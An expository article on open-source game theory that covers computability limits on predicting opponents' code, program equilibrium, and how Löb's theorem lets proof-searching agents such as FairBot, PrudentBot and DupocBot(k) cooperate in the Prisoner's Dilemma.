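# Reflective oracles and the limits of formal verification for agents that model their opponents

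## Programs, proofs and games: the background

Open-source game theory is the study of games whose players are computer programs that can read one another's source code. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) gave the field its name, although work on such games is older. The field's basic question is whether a player can always predict an opponent from its full source code. In general it can't, because someone can write an opponent that consults the player's method of prediction and then does the opposite. Prediction is still possible in some cases. Some programs search for a mathematical proof of how the opponent will act, a form of formal verification, and others run the opponent's code. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) takes a more theoretical approach, giving all the players access to an imaginary device that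 answers questions about programs that can use the same device, sometimes at random. These approaches draw on a few ideas from computability theory, logic and game theory.

### Turing machines and oracles

Stating what a program can or cannot find out requires a definition of a program that does not depend on a particular computer or language. The standard one is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. Given the current state and the symbol under the head, a fixed table of rules determines what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. If the machine reaches a halting state, it stops, and the tape then holds its output.

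A Turing machine has unlimited tape and no time limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains that these assumptions ensure that no function counts as uncomputable just because it needs too much time or memory. They also mean that no real computer can perform a task that is impossible for every Turing machine, but a task that is possible for one may still need more memory than the atoms in the universe could supply.

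Turing also constructed a universal machine, which reads the description of any other machine and reproduces its behaviour step by step. An agent with a description of its opponent can therefore try to predict what the opponent will do by simulating it. But some programs run forever, and watching one for a long time does not show whether it will stop. The halting problem is the task of deciding, for every machine and every input, whether the machine eventually halts. It is undecidable, meaning that no Turing machine gives the right answer in all cases. This result still allows methods that work on large and useful classes of programs, and much of what follows depends on choosing such a class.

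A probabilistic Turing machine can also flip coins. Fallenstein and colleagues allow coins with any rational probability of landing heads. The same code may then give different outputs on different runs, so someone who knows an opponent's code completely can at best work out probabilities, such as a 0.7 probability that the program outputs 1. The machine may also halt on some sequences of flips and run for ever on others, in which case the probabilities of its outputs add up to less than 1.

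An oracle is a device that a program can query for an answer in one step, however much computation the answer would otherwise take. The idea goes back to a paper Turing published in 1939. No one expects to build an oracle for an undecidable problem, but supposing that one exists lets us work out what would follow if certain questions were settled. The results depend on which questions the oracle answers. A halting oracle, for example, correctly answers whether any given ordinary Turing machine halts. A player with one could predict every ordinary opponent by asking whether the opponent's program halts and, if it does, running it to the end. But as Fallenstein and colleagues point out, the advantage disappears once the opponent has the oracle too, because a halting oracle covers ordinary machines and cannot in general predict machines that query it. A reflective oracle answers questions about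 machines that have access to the same oracle.

Players that model each other also need a way to refer to themselves, since a program that predicts how its opponent will play against it must specify exactly which program the opponent faces. The self-reference theorem, which logicians call Kleene's second recursion theorem, shows that a programmer can write a program that has its own source code to work with, even though containing its full text would seem to require a copy within the copy, and so on without end. More exactly, for any computable procedure f that takes the text of a program and a further input x, there is a program p that behaves on x as f does on p and x.

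The construction uses one piece of text twice, once as an instruction and once as material for the instruction to act on. An English sentence can do the same:

> Write out the following phrase and then write it again in quotation marks: "Write out the following phrase and then write it again in quotation marks:"

Following this instruction produces the instruction itself, including the quotation marks. A program built the same way can store its own text instead of printing it, then pass that text to any other computation, such as one that measures its length or compares it with the opponent's code. The theorem also extends to pairs, so two programs can each hold the other's source code.

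### Proof systems and proof budgets

A program can look for a proof about its opponent instead of running it. A proof system is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference, and a mechanical procedure must be able to check whether a given text is a valid proof. The usual example is Peano Arithmetic, whose axioms describe addition and multiplication of whole numbers and include the principle of induction. By this principle, a property holds for every whole number if it holds for 0 and if, whenever it holds for one number, it also holds for the next.

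Peano Arithmetic is a theory of numbers, so to reason about programs in it, logicians assign a number to every program, formula and proof. A claim such as "program A outputs C when its input is the text of program B" then becomes a claim about numbers. Critch and colleagues see this as one of the advantages of the approach, because results proved this way hold whatever language the programs are written in. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses Peano Arithmetic with one additional axiom, which lets the constants for "cooperate" and "defect" stand for 0 and 1 without fixing which is which.

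A proof system is sound if it proves only true statements. If a program finds a proof in a sound system that its opponent will cooperate, the opponent will cooperate. Consistency is a weaker property. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Every sound system is consistent, since a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system may still prove false statements.

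Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that any such system, if it is consistent and contains a certain amount of arithmetic, leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. His second shows that such a system cannot prove its own consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* warns against reading these results as showing that some truths are unprovable in an absolute sense. Provability is always relative to a system, and a statement that one system cannot prove is trivially provable in another that takes it as an axiom. A stronger system can therefore prove the consistency of Peano Arithmetic, though it cannot prove its own.

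The second incompleteness theorem implies that a formal system can fail to predict even a short program whose code is fully visible. For example, a program that goes through the proofs of Peano Arithmetic one by one, and halts if it reaches a proof that 0 equals 1, will run forever because Peano Arithmetic is consistent. Peano Arithmetic cannot prove that the program runs forever, because such a proof would amount to a proof of its own consistency.

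If an ordinary program halts, a step-by-step record of its computation can be turned into a proof of its output. Every true statement of the form "this program outputs C on this input" is therefore provable in Peano Arithmetic, but the proof may be too long to find in practice. A program that has to make a move in a game cannot search forever, so its designer must give it a proof budget k, the maximum length, in symbols, of the proofs it will search through. Whether a statement is true, whether it is provable at all, and whether it is provable within the budget are thus separate questions.

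An example from Critch and colleagues shows how much a limit on proof length matters. Their program searches for a proof, of at most k characters, that its opponent will defect. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. Suppose the opponent ignores its input and always defects. A proof of this is easy to write, but not in 10 characters, so with k set to 10 the search fails and the program cooperates. With k set to one billion, or around 200,000 pages of text, a proof fits easily and the program defects.

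The search is brute force. It goes through every string up to the permitted length in alphabetical order and checks whether it is a valid proof. The search always ends because there are finitely many strings, but an alphabet of 50 characters gives about 10^17 strings of length ten, and no computer could check every string of a billion characters. Practical verification tools use heuristics to guide the search, and theorists usually establish the outcome of a match by reasoning about the two programs rather than running them.

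A player that finds no proof that its opponent will cooperate has not shown that the opponent will defect. Duclaux and colleagues distinguish the fact that a statement has no proof within k symbols from two stronger facts: that its negation has such a proof, and that the system can prove that the search fails.

### Games and Nash equilibrium

Here, a game consists of a set of players, a list of actions for each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The players choose at the same time. A pure strategy is a single action played for certain, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions. A best response is a strategy that maximizes a player's expected payoff given the other players' strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the rest, so no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. John Nash proved that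 every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed.

In Matching Pennies, each of two players chooses heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ. Each cell below gives the first player's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second plays heads | Second plays tails |
|---|---|---|
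| **First plays heads** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **First plays tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, since the loser could always have won by switching. Let q be the probability that the second player chooses heads. The first player's expected payoff is then q from heads and 1 − q from tails. If q is above one half, the first player's only best response is heads, but the second player should then always choose tails, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument rules out any q below one half and, by symmetry, applies to the first player's probability. The unique equilibrium is therefore for both players to choose heads with probability one half.

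In this equilibrium, the opponent mixes evenly, so heads and tails give a player the same expected payoff, and the player gains nothing by playing heads with probability 0.5 rather than 0.9. The equilibrium still requires 0.5, because any other probability would give the opponent a reason to stop mixing evenly.

The Prisoner's Dilemma has a different structure. Each player can cooperate or defect, and the payoffs used by Duclaux and colleagues are as follows.

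| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **First defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the opponent cooperates with probability q, a cooperator expects 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1, while a defector expects 3q. Defection is therefore better by 1, whatever the opponent does. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although it gives each player 0 and mutual cooperation would give each 2.

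### Program equilibrium

That conclusion assumes that neither player's choice can depend on the other's. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) drops this assumption by having each player submit a program that can read the other's program before choosing an action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game, in which the strategies are programs. Tennenholtz started from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. His program for the Prisoner's Dilemma compares the two submitted texts, cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. When both players submit it, each receives 2. A player who submits anything else faces defection and can get at most 0, so neither has a reason to deviate. Later authors call this program CliqueBot.

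The same idea supports outcomes other than mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any payoffs that the players could get from some combination of pure or mixed strategies, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, this minimum is 0. For example, both players could submit a program that cooperates with probability one half against an exact copy and defects against everything else, for an expected payoff of 1 each. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. Access to source code thus adds many equilibria, and the theorem does not determine which one the players should aim for.

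Tennenholtz also had to make sure that every program reaches a decision, so he admitted only programs without loops, which always halt. He noted that designers working in richer languages would have to require halting separately. The copy-recognising program always halts because comparing two finite texts takes a finite number of steps. It never has to work out what its opponent would do, since an exact copy in the same position does the same thing.

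The drawback is that this program recognises only exact copies of itself. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, observes that it refuses to cooperate with a program that behaves identically but is formatted differently or written in another programming language. Two players whose programs differ only in the placement of a space would get 0 each. To cooperate with a wider range of partners, a program has to base its choice on what the opponent's code does, so it needs a way to find that out.

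## Two players of Matching Pennies who read each other's code

In Matching Pennies, one player, the matcher, wins if the two choices are the same, and the other, the mismatcher, wins if they differ. Their interests are exactly opposed, so each has a reason to be unpredictable to the other. Fallenstein and colleagues consider the case where both players are deterministic Turing machines with unlimited computing time, and each starts with the other's source code.

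Neither program flips coins, so the matcher plays either heads or tails with certainty. Suppose it plays heads. If the mismatcher predicts this correctly, it plays tails. If the matcher correctly predicts that, it also plays tails, which is a contradiction. Starting from tails leads to the same contradiction. Two deterministic players therefore cannot both predict each other correctly and act on their predictions, no matter how much computing power they have. At least one of them must make a mistake or fail to reach a prediction.

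### The loop of mutual simulation

The obvious way to predict a program is to run it. Let Copier be a matcher that runs its opponent's code, with Copier's own text as the input, and plays the output. Against a program that always plays tails, Copier gets "tails", plays tails and wins. Let Reverser be a mismatcher that runs its opponent in the same way and plays the opposite of the output.

When Copier meets Reverser, Copier starts by simulating Reverser. The simulated Reverser starts by simulating Copier, which starts by simulating Reverser again, and so on. No simulation ever returns a result, so neither player makes a move. There is no contradiction, because neither program arrives at a prediction.

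In *Modeling Rational Players*, Binmore (1987) considered a similar case, a game in which machines first exchange Gödel numbers that encode their complete designs. A perfectly rational machine ought to be able to predict any opponent from such a description, and a universal machine can do so by simulating the opponent. But it cannot predict perfectly while also playing the game, and in this sense Binmore called perfect rationality an unattainable ideal. Outside observers face a limit too, because simulation gives them a result only for matches that end, and an observer who runs Copier against Reverser also waits forever.

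McAfee also treated economic agents as computers in an unpublished 1984 manuscript, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*, which Binmore cites. The second part of Binmore's paper (1988) explores what it takes to model rational players as computing machines. The regress also appears when players have beliefs about their opponents instead of running code. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) point out that a player who maximizes expected utility needs beliefs about the others' strategies, which presumably depend on the others' reasoning about the player.

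A game normally assigns no payoff to a player who never moves, so a theory of players that may run forever needs a convention for what happens when one does. The choice of convention can decide who wins. If a program that never halts counts as playing heads, Copier beats every mismatcher. Copier copies the move of any mismatcher that halts, and when the mismatcher runs forever, so does Copier, and both count as playing heads. A convention that gave the two players different default moves would favour Reverser in the same way.

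*The IMP game* (Brand and Dowe, 2016) describes a similar asymmetry in a repeated version of Matching Pennies. The players cannot read code and see only which earlier rounds matched. Each player outputs 1 if its machine accepts the record so far and 0 if the machine rejects it or runs forever. Although the game looks symmetric, the matcher has a winning strategy.

### A program that defeats any given predictor

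Simulation is only one method, and a cleverer analysis of the code might avoid the loop. A general argument rules this out for every method that always produces an answer. Let a predictor be a program P that takes the texts of two programs, always halts, and outputs the move that one of them makes against the other. We can even allow P to output anything it likes about programs that never halt. For any such P, a programmer can write a diagonal program D, which asks for a prediction of its own behaviour and does the opposite:

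1. By the self-reference theorem, D can have its own text to work with. Given the text of an opponent B, D runs P to get a prediction of D's move against B.
2. If P outputs heads, D plays tails. If P outputs anything else, D plays heads.
3. Since P always halts, D always halts too and makes a definite move.
4. This move differs from P's output, so P is wrong about D, whichever opponent B is.

D is only a few lines longer than P, and anyone can find out what it plays by running it. A different predictor may well get D right, but it will fail on its own diagonal program. The argument depends on P always halting. A program that simulates its subject, and is allowed to run forever, is right about every program that halts. But a player who has to move cannot rely on it, because it may never return an answer.

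The task that P fails is called the consistent guessing problem, which Scott Aaronson introduced in the blog post *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*. A program that solves it must answer correctly about every machine that accepts or rejects, and must give some answer, right or wrong, about every machine that runs forever. No program can do this.

The idea of an agent that defies prediction is older than its use in game theory. As Brand and Dowe recount, Michael Scriven described a contest between a predictor and an avoider to argue that human beings are inherently unpredictable. Lewis and Richardson refuted him with an argument that rests implicitly on the halting problem. Dowe and Ray Solomonoff later independently found the same construction, and Dowe used it as another way to show that the halting problem is undecidable. The construction shows that each predictor fails on some program,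 but that program can be short, deterministic and easy for other predictors to predict, so the construction does not support Scriven's conclusion about people.

### Rice's theorem

The diagonal argument concerns a single move, but a player may want to know more about an opponent, such as whether it ever plays tails. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that the difficulty extends to all such questions. In modern terms, if a property depends only on what a program outputs for each input, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no program can decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

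A proof follows the same pattern as before. If a program T decided the property, we could take a program A that has the property and a program B that lacks it. We could then write a program that runs T on its own text and behaves like B if T outputs yes and like A if T outputs no. T would be wrong about this program.

The theorem covers only a program's behaviour. Questions about its text, such as whether it is longer than a thousand characters or an exact copy of another program, are still easy to answer, which is why Tennenholtz's copy-recognising program avoids the problem.

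Rice showed that questions about a program's behaviour as a whole can be undecidable even if we allow only primitive recursive functions, which always return a value. In repeated Matching Pennies, for example, an opponent could run a given Turing machine M for n steps in round n, then play tails if M has halted and heads otherwise. The opponent always moves, and anyone can work out its move in a given round by doing the same calculation. But it plays tails in some round if and only if M eventually halts, so a general method for deciding whether such opponents ever play tails would solve the halting problem.

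### Searching for a proof instead

A player that looks for proofs meets the same obstacle. Its opponent could be a "contrarian" that goes through all the proofs of a sound system such as Peano Arithmetic in order, looking for a proof of either "the contrarian plays heads" or "the contrarian plays tails". It plays the opposite of whichever it finds proved first.

If the contrarian found a proof that it plays heads, it would play tails, and the system would have proved a false statement, which a sound system cannot do. The same holds for tails. The system therefore can prove neither statement, even though the contrarian's code is completely visible, and the contrarian searches forever without moving.

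This argument requires only that the system be consistent, which is a weaker assumption than soundness. If the contrarian found a proof of "heads" and then played tails, the record of its run would provide a proof of "tails", and the system would contain a contradiction. Amit Sahai uses the same device in a comment on Aaronson's post. His program looks for a proof about whether it halts and does the opposite, so no consistent system of sufficient strength can settle every question about which programs halt.

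We have just shown that the contrarian never halts, but the system cannot prove this. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including "the contrarian plays heads". If the system were inconsistent, the contrarian would find such a proof and halt. So if the contrarian never halts, the system is consistent. This argument is elementary enough to carry out inside the system. If the system could also prove that the contrarian never halts, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

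*A Simple Proof of Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem Using Turing Machines* (2024) uses a similar program to derive Gödel's theorem itself for systems such as standard set theory. The program halts only if it finds a proof that it never halts. If it did halt, the system would prove both that the program halts and that it does not, and so would be inconsistent. A system that could prove its own consistency could therefore prove that the program never halts. But the program would then find that proof and halt, so the system would be inconsistent.

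Such programs need not be very large. Aaronson's *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* describes a 7,918-state Turing machine that he and Adam Yedidia wrote out in full. If the usual axioms of set theory are consistent, they cannot prove that this machine runs forever. It does run forever if a certain stronger theory is consistent.

The conclusion that the contrarian never moves relied on the system being consistent. A player who adds that consistency as an axiom can prove that this contrarian never moves, but the stronger system has a contrarian of its own. A contrarian with a proof budget eventually stops and moves, and the obstacle is then the length of the proof.

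### Why a halting oracle does not help

An oracle for consistent guessing would let the players predict every ordinary program that halts. This oracle is weaker than one that solves the halting problem, which seems to be the source of the difficulty. *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* compares the two problems, both of which are uncomputable.

Either oracle stops being useful once the opponent can use it too. Suppose a predictor P queries a halting oracle and covers all machines with access to the same oracle. The diagonal program D runs P, so D must also be able to query the oracle. P therefore covers D, and the four steps above apply unchanged.

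A stronger oracle could decide which machines with a halting oracle halt, and a player who had it could predict D. But machines with the stronger oracle could not, in general, predict one another, and the same would be true for every stronger oracle after that. Logicians call the resulting series of increasingly hard problems the arithmetical hierarchy, and Brand and Dowe prove counterparts of their results at every level of it. A player one level above its opponent has a decisive advantage, but two players on the same level still face the original problem.

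### What restricted classes allow

These results rule out a single method that works for every opponent, but not methods that work for particular opponents or limited classes of them. As Rice wrote, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, applied this idea to players whose algorithms are common knowledge. He showed that they can act rationally if the games are limited to a natural subset of solvable games and the opponents to those that use rational algorithms. The outcome is then a Nash equilibrium. Rational play is also possible on many other domains of games and opponents, but each domain requires its own algorithm. A designer therefore has to decide in advance which opponents to prepare for.

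Duclaux and colleagues require every program in the class to halt against every other, which excludes pairs such as Copier and Reverser. Since no general test can determine whether a set of programs meets this condition, a designer has to build it in, for example with a limit on running time. If every program must stop within T steps, running an opponent for T steps reveals its move. But a predictor for the whole class needs about T steps. The diagonal program runs the predictor and takes only slightly longer than it does. If the predictor finished well within the limit, the diagonal program would too, and the predictor would be wrong about a member of the class. For the same reason, two players with the same limit cannot both simulate each other in full.

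Finite automata are a more restricted class, with a fixed number of states and no other memory. The automaton below plays repeated Matching Pennies as the mismatcher and changes state according to the matcher's last move.

| State | Move in this state | Next state if the matcher plays heads | Next state if the matcher plays tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | heads | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | heads | 1 | 3 |
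| 3 | tails | 3 | 3 |

To find out whether this opponent can ever play tails, the matcher starts with the automaton's set of initial states, {1}, and keeps adding the states that can come next. This gives {1, 2} and then {1, 2, 3}. State 3 plays tails, so the opponent can play tails, but the table shows that it does so only after the matcher has played tails twice in a row. A matcher that always plays heads keeps the automaton in state 1 and wins every round.

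If state 2 led back to state 1 in both cases, the set would stop growing at {1, 2}. The matcher would then have a proof that the opponent never plays tails, whatever happens and however long they play. With n states the set can grow at most n − 1 times, so the check always ends. There is no general way to answer the same question for programs that always move.

A program with 300 bits of memory can have about 10^90 states, too many for a check to list one by one. Predicting only the next move takes far less computation, because the matcher just has to keep track of the current state.

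Finding the best reply to an automaton may also take more computing power than the automaton has. Nachbar and Zame, in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, note that every automaton strategy has a best response that is also an automaton, but there may be no automaton that can find it. A Turing machine can always find it. Against opponents that are also Turing machines, however, a Turing machine can fail, because in some repeated games some computable strategies have no computable best response. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (2020) identifies the games in which this happens when payoffs are long-run averages.

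### Mixed strategies and special players

Classical game theory avoids the contradiction by letting the players randomise. In equilibrium, each chooses heads or tails with equal probability, so a player can correctly predict only the odds of the opponent's choice and cannot exploit them.

The source of the randomness matters. Brand and Dowe consider repeated Matching Pennies between deterministic programs that always halt. Each player may draw its program from any probability distribution, but the program cannot randomize once play begins. They prove that this game has no Nash equilibrium. If the mismatcher picks one of 1,000 programs, for example, the matcher can store all 1,000, predict with the first until it makes an error, then switch to the next, and so on. The matcher loses at most 999 rounds, however long the game lasts.

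Randomizing over infinitely many programs does not protect the mismatcher either, because the matcher can choose a finite list that contains the mismatcher's program with probability as close to 1 as it likes. The matcher can therefore win almost all the rounds on average against any fixed strategy. The mismatcher can do the same to the matcher by playing the opposite of the move it predicts. In an equilibrium both would have to win almost every round, which is impossible.

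A probabilistic Turing machine can restore the equilibrium by flipping a fair coin in every round. But a program that does this and ignores its opponent has not calculated that it is a good move. Fallenstein and colleagues point out that a player that tries to calculate this by running its opponent many times and averaging the payoffs may fall back into an infinite loop if the opponent is doing the same.

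Their broader complaint is that classical game theory treats players as special objects. A game's description must list every player, and the theory assigns each one a probability distribution without treating its decisions as computations that take place in the world. They argue that players are physical objects, no more fundamental than rocks or clouds. They object to the theory's foundations, not to the equilibrium in Matching Pennies. The objection matters for a program that has to use a model of its surroundings to choose an action, because the program may not know which parts of those surroundings are players, and some of those players may be running the same kind of calculation about it.

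## Programs that cooperate when they can prove the opponent will

No proof can settle what the contrarian does, but a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma may want its cooperation to be provable, because an opponent who can prove it might cooperate in return. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied programs that rely on this. The simplest, FairBot, cooperates if Peano Arithmetic (PA) proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects. The self-reference theorem allows FairBot's code to mention FairBot.

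FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, because there is a short proof that CooperateBot will cooperate. It defects against DefectBot, which always defects, because no such proof exists. Unlike Tennenholtz's CliqueBot, FairBot does not require its opponent's code to be written in a particular way.

FairBot searches through proofs of every length, so as an ordinary program it would run forever whenever no proof exists. Barasz and colleagues avoid this by treating their agents as formulas of arithmetic. An agent cooperates if its formula is true of the opponent and defects otherwise. A version that searches only proofs of at most k symbols always halts, and it cooperates if it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates with it. Critch and colleagues call this version DUPOC(k), for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and it is also commonly called DupocBot(k).

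### Why soundness protects FairBot

A program is unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates. PA is sound, so whenever FairBot cooperates, its opponent does too. The same argument applies to DupocBot(k) for every k, since a smaller budget can only make it miss proofs.

Consistency alone would not protect FairBot from exploitation. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA remains consistent when the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" is added to it. Suppose an opponent cooperates if PA proves that 0 equals 1, and defects otherwise. It defects, but the new system proves that it cooperates, so a FairBot that relied on this system would cooperate and receive −1. This failure requires an opponent whose search for a proof is unlimited. If the opponent halts after choosing to defect, the record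 of its run is a proof that it defects, and a consistent system cannot also prove that it cooperates.

### What two FairBots do

When FairBot meets FairBot, each cooperates only if PA proves that the other does. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look possible at first, because there could be a proof if they cooperate and there is none to find if they defect. Most people expect defection, since each program seems to need the other to cooperate first. When Critch and colleagues asked around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty about DupocBot, about 95% predicted that the proof search would run out and the programs would defect.

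In fact they cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first showed this in an unpublished draft, using a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □A for the sentence of arithmetic "PA proves A", and → for "if ... then". Löb's theorem is as follows:

> If PA proves □A → A, then PA proves A.

Since PA is sound, □A → A is true for every sentence A. By Löb's theorem, however, PA proves this implication only when it also proves A. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where A is "0 equals 1", because □A → A then amounts to the claim that PA is consistent.

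Barasz and colleagues give the proof for two FairBots whose code may differ. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B "the second FairBot cooperates with the first". PA can prove each of these lines:

1. □B → A, and □A → B. This is just what the two programs do.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B), from line 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both statements yields a proof of each.
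4. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 3 and 2.
5. A and B, from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

PA therefore proves that both programs cooperate. Each FairBot finds the part of this result that concerns its opponent, and cooperates.

### Why there is no infinite regress

Copier and Reverser never finish because each has to run the other to the end. The proof above avoids this problem because it uses only the general fact that a FairBot will cooperate if a suitable proof exists, and doesn't retrace either FairBot's search.

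It may still seem that the argument has no starting point. The proof of Löb's theorem supplies one, in the form of a sentence that refers to itself. Let M be "both FairBots cooperate", so that line 4 above is □M → M. By a construction like the one behind the self-reference theorem, there is a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to "if PA proves L, then M". PA can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves L. Then PA also proves the equivalent sentence □L → M.
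2. PA also proves □L, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation that PA can reproduce.
3. Combining these two proofs gives a proof of M. So □L → □M.
4. Since □M → M, it follows that □L → M.
5. But □L → M is equivalent to L, so this is a proof of L.
6. Since PA has now proved L, it proves □L, and by step 4 it proves M.

The argument is finite, and no step assumes that either program has already cooperated. It works for cooperation but not for defection because FairBot defects by default and cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate.

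Critch and colleagues conjectured that a proof could do without L by referring to itself as a whole: "this proof is a proof of M, so M is provable, so M". *Open technical problem*, a post posing the same challenge, suggests that such a proof would be easier to understand than the usual one. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb’s Theorem* instead uses a lemma by James Payor: if PA proves □(□A → A) → A, then PA proves A. The lemma suits agents that cooperate when they can prove "if it is provable that everyone cooperates, then everyone does". If A is "everyone cooperates", a group of such agents satisfies the lemma's condition, so they all cooperate. The post estimates that this approach is roughly three times as efficient in terms of proof length and complexity.

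### PrudentBot and the stronger system

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, although it could defect and receive 3 instead of 2. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault. They argue that many things in the world resemble CooperateBot because they benefit us whatever we do. Their example is a cold virus that could mutate into a more dangerous form but doesn't, and nobody feels obliged to repay it by spreading the infection.

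Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if two conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 is Peano arithmetic (PA) with the additional axiom that PA is consistent. PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. PrudentBot cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it and PA+1 proves that its opponent will defect against DefectBot, which always defects. The first condition makes PrudentBot unexploitable. CooperateBot fails the second because it cooperates with every opponent, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

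To see why the second condition needs a stronger system, suppose the opponent is FairBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent system proves everything, so a proof that PA lacks some proof is also a proof that PA is consistent, which PA can't provide. PA+1 has PA's consistency as an axiom. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so it would be inconsistent if it also proved that DefectBot cooperates. PA+1 can therefore prove that PA has no such proof, and so that FairBot defects.

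Barasz and colleagues work with "modal agents", whose choices depend only on whether certain statements about the opponent's actions towards the agent itself or towards simpler agents are provable. We can find the outcome of a match mechanically by evaluating statements at levels numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each level, "PA proves A" counts as true if A is true at all lower levels. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every claim that something is provable counts as true there. A statement about a match is provable in PA if it is true at every level, and in PA+n if it is true at level n and every higher level. Its value at all sufficiently high levels tells us what actually happens in the match.

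| Statement | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot cooperates with FairBot | true | true | true |
| FairBot defects against DefectBot | false | true | true |
| PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot | true | true | true |
| PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot | false | false | true |
| A PrudentBot that uses PA for both conditions cooperates with FairBot | true | false | false |

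In the second row, the statement is false at level 0, so PA+1 proves it but PA doesn't. In the last row, the modified PrudentBot requires that statement to be true at all lower levels, which it isn't from level 1 onwards. The modified program therefore defects against FairBot and, for the same reason, against itself. Two of the paper's authors wrote a program to check their results, and Critch and colleagues describe it as fast enough to run tournaments between dozens of these agents.

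PrudentBot's second condition also has to refer to a third party. Barasz and colleagues prove that if a modal agent considers only how its opponent acts towards it, and PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, then the agent also cooperates with CooperateBot. PA proves that both opponents cooperate with the agent, so the agent cannot tell them apart.

### What changes when proofs have a length limit

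The argument so far allows proofs of any length. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016; journal version 2019) proves a version of Löb's theorem for programs that can only search for proofs up to a limited length. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, such as "two copies of DupocBot(k) cooperate". Suppose the proof system can prove, for all k at once, that p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most k symbols. Then p(k) is true for every k above some threshold, and the system can prove this too. DupocBot(k) meets the condition because its code makes both copies cooperate if there is a proof of at most k symbols that they cooperate.

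The theorem requires a proof system that can describe any computable function, introduce abbreviations in the middle of a proof, and write the number k in about log k symbols, as binary notation does. The traditional notation of PA writes 5 as SSSSS0, where S means "the successor of", so writing k even once would use up a budget of k symbols.

The last requirement is that, given a proof of n symbols, the system can prove that the proof is valid without using too many more symbols. Critch and colleagues assume that e × n symbols are enough, for some constant e. Critch's original theorem allows faster growth. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker, polynomial bound for their own system, and this bound is still enough.

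We can see why cooperation appears when k is large by repeating the proof of Löb's theorem while keeping track of proof lengths. Let L(k) be the sentence "if L(k) has a proof of at most √k symbols, then both copies of DupocBot(k) cooperate".

1. Suppose L(k) has such a proof. Verifying it inside the system takes at most e × √k symbols.
2. Combining the proof and its verification gives a proof that both programs cooperate. It has about √k + e√k symbols, plus some multiple of log k.
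3. For large k this is less than k, so both programs find a proof and cooperate.
4. Steps 1 to 3 treat k as a variable. They therefore form a single proof, of some fixed length, that L(k) holds for every large k.
5. To obtain a proof of L(k) for one particular k, we only have to write in the digits of k, which adds about log k symbols. For large k the total is less than √k, so the condition in L(k) is met and both programs cooperate.

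If k is 10^12, for example, √k is one million, while k has only 40 binary digits. Doubling k doubles the room for proofs but adds only one binary digit to k, so the necessary proof fits once k is large enough. If k is too small, both programs defect.

The theorem does not specify how large k must be. In September 2026, Levine listed an explicit threshold as an open problem and suggested, as a first experiment, writing two simple agents for a weak proof system and tabulating the smallest k at which they cooperate. Knowing the threshold would show whether this kind of cooperation is practical or only possible in principle.

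The two programs don't need the same code or the same budget. Critch calls an agent "G-fair" if it cooperates whenever it can prove that its opponent will, with a search limit of k plus an allowance G that depends on the length of the opponent's code. The allowance lets an agent reason about an opponent with a far larger budget. If G grows fast enough, any two G-fair agents cooperate once both budgets exceed some threshold.

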